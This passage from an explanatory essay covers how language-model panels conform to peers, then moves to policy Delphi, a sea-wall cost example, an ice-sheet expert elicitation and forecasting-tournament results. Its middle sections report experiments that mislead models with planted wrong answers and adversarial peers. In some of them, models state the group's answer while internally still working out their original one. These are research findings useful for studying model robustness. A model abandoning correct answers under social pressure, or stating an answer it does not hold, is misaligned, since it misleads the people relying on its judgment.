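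Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of making models steadier. Five were instructions to take a step such as reflecting on the first answer or considering an opposing view, and then answer immediately. Instructions that made a model keep more of its right answers also made it reject more corrections. Reflection, the strongest of the published methods, raised resistance on general knowledge by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3.

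Whether the instruction to reflect improves accuracy depends on how often the peers are right. In 100 cases where a model has the correct answer and faces a unanimous wrong group, reflection produces about eight more correct answers. In 100 cases where the model is wrong and the group is right, it produces about 15 fewer. On general knowledge, the instruction therefore improves accuracy only if the first situation is at least about twice as common as the second. An organisation could measure both frequencies with seed questions before giving its panellists the instruction.

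Having the model work through the problem before answering was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity. It did so only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, raising resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that mainly require recall, neither changed reliably. This fits the evidence from human panels that exchanging reasons helps mainly when the reasons contain information that others can check. A panellist estimating drug resistance can check a colleague's arithmetic or look up a cited infection rate, but can't derive next year's rate from first principles.

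### Much of the apparent herding is anchoring

These experiments present a wrong answer and attribute it to somebody. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested what happens without the attribution. They asked six small open models questions from seven collections. After each first answer, they inserted six lines that all gave the same wrong option and then asked again. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and all have successors.

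| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Compared with asking again, text attributed to an expert panel raised the share of reversed answers by 69.1 percentage points. The same text with no speaker raised it by 56.2 points, so about four-fifths of the apparent conformity to the experts occurred without attributing the text to them. Attributing the answer to numbered people led to fewer reversals than attributing it to no one.

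In the terms used for human panels, this looks more like anchoring than herding. The models moved towards an answer because they had seen it, whether or not it came from a peer. They may have treated the unattributed text as evidence, since labelling it an "unrelated random string" weakened the effect considerably in a separate test. But even with that label, the text reversed 52% of correct answers, which is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

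Removing names and job titles from the second-round feedback, as Delphi does, will do little to stop language models from copying one another, because they are influenced mostly by the answers themselves. The analyst could instead send the arguments without the numbers and see whether the panellists still change their answers. Models may also treat six copies of one claim as separate evidence, so if three panellists give the same reason, the feedback should state it once.

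### Comparison with people

The most direct comparison with human conformity varies group membership. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions, each with a wrong answer shared by seven peers. Some versions of the prompt placed the model and its peers in the same group or in different groups, such as AI assistants and humans, or an arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The human figures used for comparison come from a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues.

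| Wrong majority | People who conformed | Models that conformed |
|---|---|---|
| No group named | 32% | 13.3% |
| Same group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Other group | 8% | 7.6% |

Both people and models followed their own group more, but group membership had a much smaller effect on the models. The tasks differed, so the table doesn't show that models are generally less conformist than people. The 13.3% rate is far below those Hu and Qu found, mostly because the models, questions and prompts were different, so no single number describes how much language models conform.

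People and models differed more clearly in how they responded to an ally. In Asch's original experiments, one other person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Hussain and Nielbo found that a correct dissenter helped, but the peers in their experiment had no group labels.

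An analyst who mixes models from different companies should therefore leave the company names out of the feedback, or a panellist may discount a good argument because of its source. Letting the models reason before answering also helped. It removed most of the effects of group membership and, when no group was named, halved conformity to 6.7%.

### Models that give in but still work out the original answer

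Analysts would like to know whether a panellist that changes its answer was persuaded. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for signs of persuasion inside four open models. They used two-step questions, such as which country contains a person's city of birth. To answer, a model has to work out the city, which nobody mentions in the conversation.

Each model answered correctly by itself and was then shown three peers agreeing on a wrong country. As it began its second answer, the researchers examined its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model is disposed to produce. The score is how often the original city was among the top 100 candidates in selected layers, minus the same figure for an unrelated city. A score of 0 means the original city appeared no more often than the unrelated one.

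They also repeated the experiment with the model's own first answer hidden:

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace, visible | Trace, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The traces come from cases where the model gave in. With the first answer hidden, all four models still worked out the step that led to their original answer while stating the peers' answer. This resembles a person who publicly goes along with a group but privately disagrees. The resemblance may be superficial, though, because a model can represent a city without believing that it leads to the right answer. The trace's size also depends heavily on the cut-off. With the top ten candidates instead of the top 100, the trace almost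 disappeared in every model except Qwen3.5-4B, where it fell to 0.12.

Ni and Zou also strengthened the original city's signal inside the models. At the best setting, this brought back Qwen3.5-4B's original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated city's signal. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, and the method had no effect on the other two models. The original reasoning was therefore still usable in at least one model and perhaps two.

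In debates between three copies of a model, a vote on these hidden answers, read from the models' internal activity, was no more accurate in the first round of discussion than a vote on the stated answers. An analyst who has kept the first-round estimates already knows what each panellist answered before it was shown the others' answers.

The finding about hiding the first answer may be more useful in practice. Three of the four models gave in less often when their first answer was visible, and for Qwen3.5-4B the difference was very large. Many Delphi studies already show panellists their own earlier scores next to the group's. Someone building a panel of models could easily leave this out by starting a new conversation for each round. Showing the first answer makes most of these models steadier but, like any source of resistance, it helps only when that answer was right.

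### When one model hears the panel and decides

Some systems replace the second round and the pooling with a single model that reads everyone's answers and decides. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a deciding model the opinions of five peers, some of whom were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all now old.

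Most of the deciding models coped with one or two misleading peers out of five, but their accuracy collapsed with three. When all five were misleading, Gemma 3 12B got fewer than 10% of the questions right. A majority vote would also fail with three wrong peers, so the collapse alone doesn't show that a deciding model is worse than a vote. A model might improve on a vote by recognising a good argument from the minority, but these models seldom recognised one.

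A vote is clearly safer in one respect, because software that counts votes or takes a median gives a three-paragraph argument the same weight as a one-sentence answer. Ko and colleagues found that a single misleading peer did more damage when it wrote more, even though the other four were trying to answer correctly.

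## Turning pooled judgments into policy advice

A median or a vote can sum up what a panel believes is true, but an official usually has to recommend what the government should do, which facts alone don't determine.

### A sea wall, split into facts and values

Suppose a coastal council can build a lower sea wall for £40 million or a higher one for £90 million. It asks nine engineers how likely a major flood is before 2100 with each wall. Their pooled answers are 27% with the lower wall and 5% with the higher one. A major flood would cause £200 million of damage. For each wall,

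expected total cost = cost of the wall + chance of a flood × damage

This gives £94 million for the lower wall and £100 million for the higher one, so the lower wall looks like the better buy.

The building costs, the chance of a flood and the repair bill are factual estimates. Someone could in principle check each of them later, so the council can ask for ranges, score the engineers on seed questions and pool their answers.

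The value judgments are easier to miss, but they can lead two councillors who accept every engineering figure to want different walls. The calculation counts a pound of damage in 2090 the same as a pound today. It leaves out who pays for the wall and who lives behind it, and it counts the loss of the old harbour quarter only as a repair bill. If councillors think that sparing people this loss is worth another £50 million, the damage rises to £250 million and the higher wall becomes cheaper, at £102.5 million against £107.5 million. The two walls cost the same when the damage is about £227 million.

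### Why accuracy can't weight values

A system can weight experts by performance only if it can score their estimates against known outcomes. The council can compare an engineer's estimates of last winter's tides with the gauge readings, but no measurement will show whether the harbour quarter was worth an extra £30 million or £50 million.

The council could still give residents the engineers' seed questions and weight their wishes by their scores. But the weights would measure knowledge of tides, and a resident who knows nothing about tides has just as much to lose. The weights would probably also shift influence towards people with a technical education.

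Facts can still change what people want. A resident who demands the higher wall because she thinks a flood is 80% likely may change her mind when she sees the engineers' figures, so the council should present the estimates before it asks for preferences. If people still disagree after seeing them, scoring people won't settle the disagreement.

The council then needs another way to decide whose preferences count. It can seek representation, by consulting a group that resembles the people affected or by leaving the choice to elected councillors. It can also hold a vote, but the result may depend on the voting rule. Suppose residents rank three options:

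| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Lower wall | Higher wall | Move the quarter inland |
| 35% | Move the quarter inland | Higher wall | Lower wall |
| 25% | Higher wall | Lower wall | Move the quarter inland |

If only first choices count, the lower wall wins. In head-to-head votes, the higher wall beats the lower wall by 60% to 40% and beats moving inland by 65% to 35%.

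Advisers can also leave the preferences uncombined. They describe the options, the probable effects of each, and who would gain or lose, then elected officials choose. This is the most open approach, though the advisers still decide which options to list. The people who will live in the harbour quarter in 2090 have no say under any of these methods.

### Turoff's policy Delphi

Murray Turoff, one of the editors of the 1975 collection on Delphi, had introduced a version for policy questions in 1969. It looks for the strongest opposing arguments instead of a consensus. Turoff held that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees", and that decision-makers want a group to lay out the options and evidence, not to decide for them. A policy Delphi with ten to fifty people prepares the ground for a smaller committee. It has six stages:

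1. State the issue.
2. List the options.
3. Collect people's first positions and see where they disagree.
4. Ask for the assumptions and facts behind each position.
5. Have the panel judge those reasons.
6. Have the panel judge the options again.

This would take five rounds, but organisers usually manage with three or four by drafting the obvious options themselves. Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and their confidence that it is valid. They can decline to judge, but the scales have no neutral midpoint, because organisers learn very little from a neutral answer.

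Rating desirability and feasibility separately helps to sort facts from values. If an engineer shows that the harbour quarter can be moved, that may change the mind of someone who called the move desirable but unfeasible, but not someone who called it feasible but undesirable. Turoff thought it essential to find out whether people disagree because they are uncertain about the consequences or because their interests differ. More research can help with uncertainty, but conflicting interests have to be settled by negotiation or a vote.

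Turoff also describes a simple measure of polarisation, which J. B. Schneider used in a study of highway planning in Seattle. For each option, the organiser adds up the differences between every pair of groups' average ratings. Suppose harbour residents, inland taxpayers and engineers give moving the quarter average desirability ratings of 1.4, 3.6 and 2.0 out of 4. The polarisation score is 2.2 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 4.4. If they give the higher wall 3.5, 3.0 and 3.2, its score is 1.0. Combining everyone's ratings into one average for each option would hide this difference in polarisation.

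In 1970, the American Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a policy Delphi on civil defence, a topic on which they knew people strongly disagreed. Panellists had to choose between "should" and "should not" and give the best arguments on the various sides. The panellists produced about eight times as much material as the organisers had sent them. Some policy panels begin in agreement and end in disagreement, as people realise that the issue is less simple than they thought. That result would count as a failure in an ordinary Delphi study with a consensus threshold.

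Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016), in *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds*, studied a real panel evaluating reforms to farming and forestry policy. As in other Delphi studies, panellists changed their answers in response to the majority's position, but those from interest groups did so less than officials, researchers and campaigners. If the organisers had averaged the final answers, any shift in the average would have come mostly from the people with the least at stake. Reporting each group's answers separately makes more sense.

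The arguments for policy Delphi rely largely on examples, and there is little evidence that the method leads to better decisions. It also takes a lot of work, and Turoff warns that votes on policy statements are very sensitive to wording.

### The ice-sheet elicitation

The factual part of a policy question needs people who can predict the answer. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, Morgan (2014) recommends elicitation only when the best available research still leaves too little knowledge to make a timely decision, and warns that it is not a cheap substitute for research. In slides based on that paper, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan adds that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on human behaviour. The council's engineers may be able to estimate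 how often waves will top a wall, but perhaps nobody can predict how many people will live behind it in 2090.

Melting ice sheets are a better subject because their future depends on physics. But models still represent some of the processes poorly, and people who build coastal defences can't wait for better models. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used the classical model to estimate how much the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level.

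Twenty-two experts attended two-day workshops in early 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London. Of the nine others invited, four couldn't attend and five didn't want to. The experts discussed what the questions meant and then answered privately. For each ice sheet, they gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for snow accumulation, surface runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea. Their estimates covered four dates between 2050 and 2300 under two scenarios, in which warming by 2100 reaches 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial levels. Because the scenarios fixed the temperature, disagreements about warming didn't affect the estimates.

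The experts also judged how likely extremes were to occur together. For instance, if discharge from Greenland exceeds an expert's 95th percentile, how likely is runoff to exceed its 95th percentile too? The probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but a hot century could increase both. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

The experts also answered 16 seed questions. In the predecessor study of 2012, one such question was how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009/2010. On the second day, the experts saw preliminary pooled results and could revise their answers, but few did.

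Two experts had misunderstood the task, so the analysts left out their answers. Eight of the remaining 20 had a statistical accuracy above 0.01, and only these eight received any weight. The cut-off with the best combined score would have kept just two people. Bamber and colleagues chose the looser one so that both workshops would be well represented, which made the ranges somewhat wider. Even a purely factual estimate therefore involved a decision about representation. The pooled answer's scores barely changed when the analysts removed any one expert or seed question, although individual experts' weights varied widely in the separate cross-validation by Cooke and colleagues. The results for 2100 were:

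| | 2°C of warming | 5°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, median | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| Ice sheets, 90% range | 3–81 cm | 7–178 cm |
| Total sea-level rise, median | 69 cm | 111 cm |
| Total sea-level rise, 90% range | 36–126 cm | 62–238 cm |

The totals combine the panel's estimates with existing projections for warming oceans, glaciers and water stored on land. In 2013, the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science body, had reported only a "likely" range for the ice sheets' contribution, covering about the middle two-thirds of the probability. The top of that range was 35 cm under high emissions. After adjusting for the difference in warming, Bamber and colleagues put the top of the equivalent range at 94 cm.

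The experts' written reasons give some idea of why they were uncertain, which the pooled range doesn't show. Eighteen of the 22 thought that external forcing, such as global warming, was largely or entirely responsible for Greenland's faster loss of ice. On West Antarctica, seven favoured natural variability, seven put more weight on external forcing, and eight gave the two equal weight.

### How planners used it, and what critics said

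The IPCC drew on this elicitation and a larger expert survey to describe high-end sea-level rise in its next major report, in 2021. It separated "medium confidence" projections from "low confidence" ones that include poorly understood ice processes. NZ SeaRise's *Shared socioeconomic pathways* gives New Zealand's planners the same choice, with medium-confidence scenarios to 2150 and low-confidence ones to 2300. It describes the low-confidence scenarios as extreme but plausible.

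Planners who are given both kinds of projection still have to decide which to build for. Benjamin Horton and Benjamin Grandey, who study sea-level rise, report that planners have great difficulty deciding when to use models and when to use expert elicitation. They propose a method that combines the two into one probability distribution. The Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* is more cautious, telling British users that scientists can't currently quantify how likely the outcomes above the likely range are. It describes a "low-likelihood, high impact" storyline instead. The elicitation does assign probabilities to those outcomes, so the two sources disagree about how much is known.

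Critics had raised this problem before the 2019 study appeared. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (2018) accepts that elicitation can be valuable when analysts can check experts against known data, but says such checks are difficult for events that nobody has observed. It also cites Le Cozannet and colleagues' argument that experts' knowledge is compatible with too many probability distributions. Seed questions only partly answer this objection, because they can show that a glaciologist judges recent measurements well, but not that the same skill extends to forecasting an ice sheet's collapse in 2200.

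The choice of weights matters too. In a briefing for the experts, the analysts reworked the 2012 study for 3°C of warming. The estimate of the ice sheets' median contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 58 cm when all nine experts had equal weight, but 31 cm with performance weights, which gave all the influence to two of them. A planner who sees only one of these figures can't know how much the estimate depends on the weights.

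### When discussion leaves experts apart

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Over four months, participants made forecasts alone and in groups. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for rationales that improved other people's forecasts.

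The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups argued for months but barely moved towards each other. An adviser who averaged the two overall figures would report 3.5%, which hardly anyone in the typical range of either group would recognise as their view.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions whose answers had become known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes.

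| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are limited evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI, so they amount to fewer than four separate tests. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate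 on AI but less accurate on carbon removal.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The pooled median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending past trends. Short-range accuracy was unrelated to people's views on long-run risk, so scores on seed questions would have given an adviser little reason to prefer either group's view of that risk.

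More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. After AI's progress in 2026, 1% looks much too low. Even if it is, that wouldn't show which group is right about extinction, because an AI system can be very capable without killing everyone.

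### What the advice should show

Morgan would usually not combine experts' judgments, because a panel is meant to show the range of responsible judgment in a field, not to serve as an opinion poll. If experts have different theories of how something works, their combined distribution may represent nobody's view. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold for River Rehabilitation* makes the same point about different schools of thought, and suggests analysing how each would affect the decision.

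A pooled estimate is still useful, as the tournament's scores show, provided that the reader can see what went into it. For the sea wall, the council's advice could contain the following:

| Part of the advice | What the council would read |
|---|---|
| Pooled estimate and rule | 27% with the lower wall and 5% with the higher one, as a plain average of nine engineers' final answers |
| First-round spread | 10% to 55% with the lower wall |
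| Clusters and reasons | Six engineers average 20% and 2%. Three average 40% and 10%, because they expect West Antarctica to lose ice faster |
| Missing people | Two oceanographers declined. The panel included no one who had studied the local seabed |

The clusters matter most here because they lead to different choices of wall. With the larger group's figures, the lower wall costs £80 million in total and the higher one £94 million. With the smaller group's, the lower wall costs £120 million and the higher one £110 million. The lower wall is cheaper on the pooled estimate, but a third of the engineers gave figures that make the higher wall cheaper.

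Who is missing from the panel can matter just as much. In an elicitation on two flame retardants, *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks of Decabromodiphenyl ether (decaBDE) and Hexabromocyclododecane (HBCD)* concluded that the choice of experts had almost certainly affected the outcome. The experts also complained that they could tick "very low confidence" but not "out of my expertise". An analyst who offers the second option can report how many experts felt qualified to answer each question.

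### The case for one clear answer

The council can build only one wall, and it can't choose one from a table of disagreements alone. Keeping estimates separate also produces many combinations. If experts form three clusters on each of five quantities, there are 243. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models to Inform Survival Extrapolation* makes this argument for health economics, where a larger model often needs a single distribution as its input and separate ones can burden the decision-maker with scenarios.

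Officials also ask for simplicity. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) describes a year of research on Policy Atlas, an AI tool for finding and summarising policy evidence. The British charity Nesta has piloted it with 50 users in two government departments. Former advisers to the prime minister wanted to see quickly what the balance of evidence suggested, and the researchers concluded that users need a defensible top-line view. But a researcher at the health department said that although the tool saved a great deal of time, understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. These findings come from interviews by the tool's developers, so they show what officials want but not how they respond to dissent.

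Simplifying a probability into a word can also change the message. Morgan reports that among senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and one adviser's "likely" could overlap with another's "not likely". An AI tool that turns 27% into "unlikely" would introduce the same confusion.

Summaries can also leave out the conditions on a number. A University of Hawaii slide about the ice-sheet study has the headline *10% chance of sea level exceeding 6.5 ft by 2100* (6.5 ft is about two metres). That is roughly right for 5°C of warming, but the study's estimate for 2°C is below 1%, so a planner who reads only the headline could overestimate the risk more than tenfold.

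Policy advice can give a clear answer and still show dissent. An analyst can repeat the decision analysis using the figures from each cluster of experts with similar judgments. If every cluster favours the same option, the disagreement can go in an appendix; otherwise, it belongs next to the recommendation. An AI tool could run these comparisons in seconds, but the analyst should supply the clusters because AI summaries tend to represent unusual opinions slightly less well than common ones.

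The advice to the council could be to build the lower wall unless councillors think the three engineers are right about West Antarctica, or would pay more than £27 million beyond the repair bill to spare the harbour quarter. The councillors have to decide what the harbour quarter is worth, even if the engineers still disagree about the ice.
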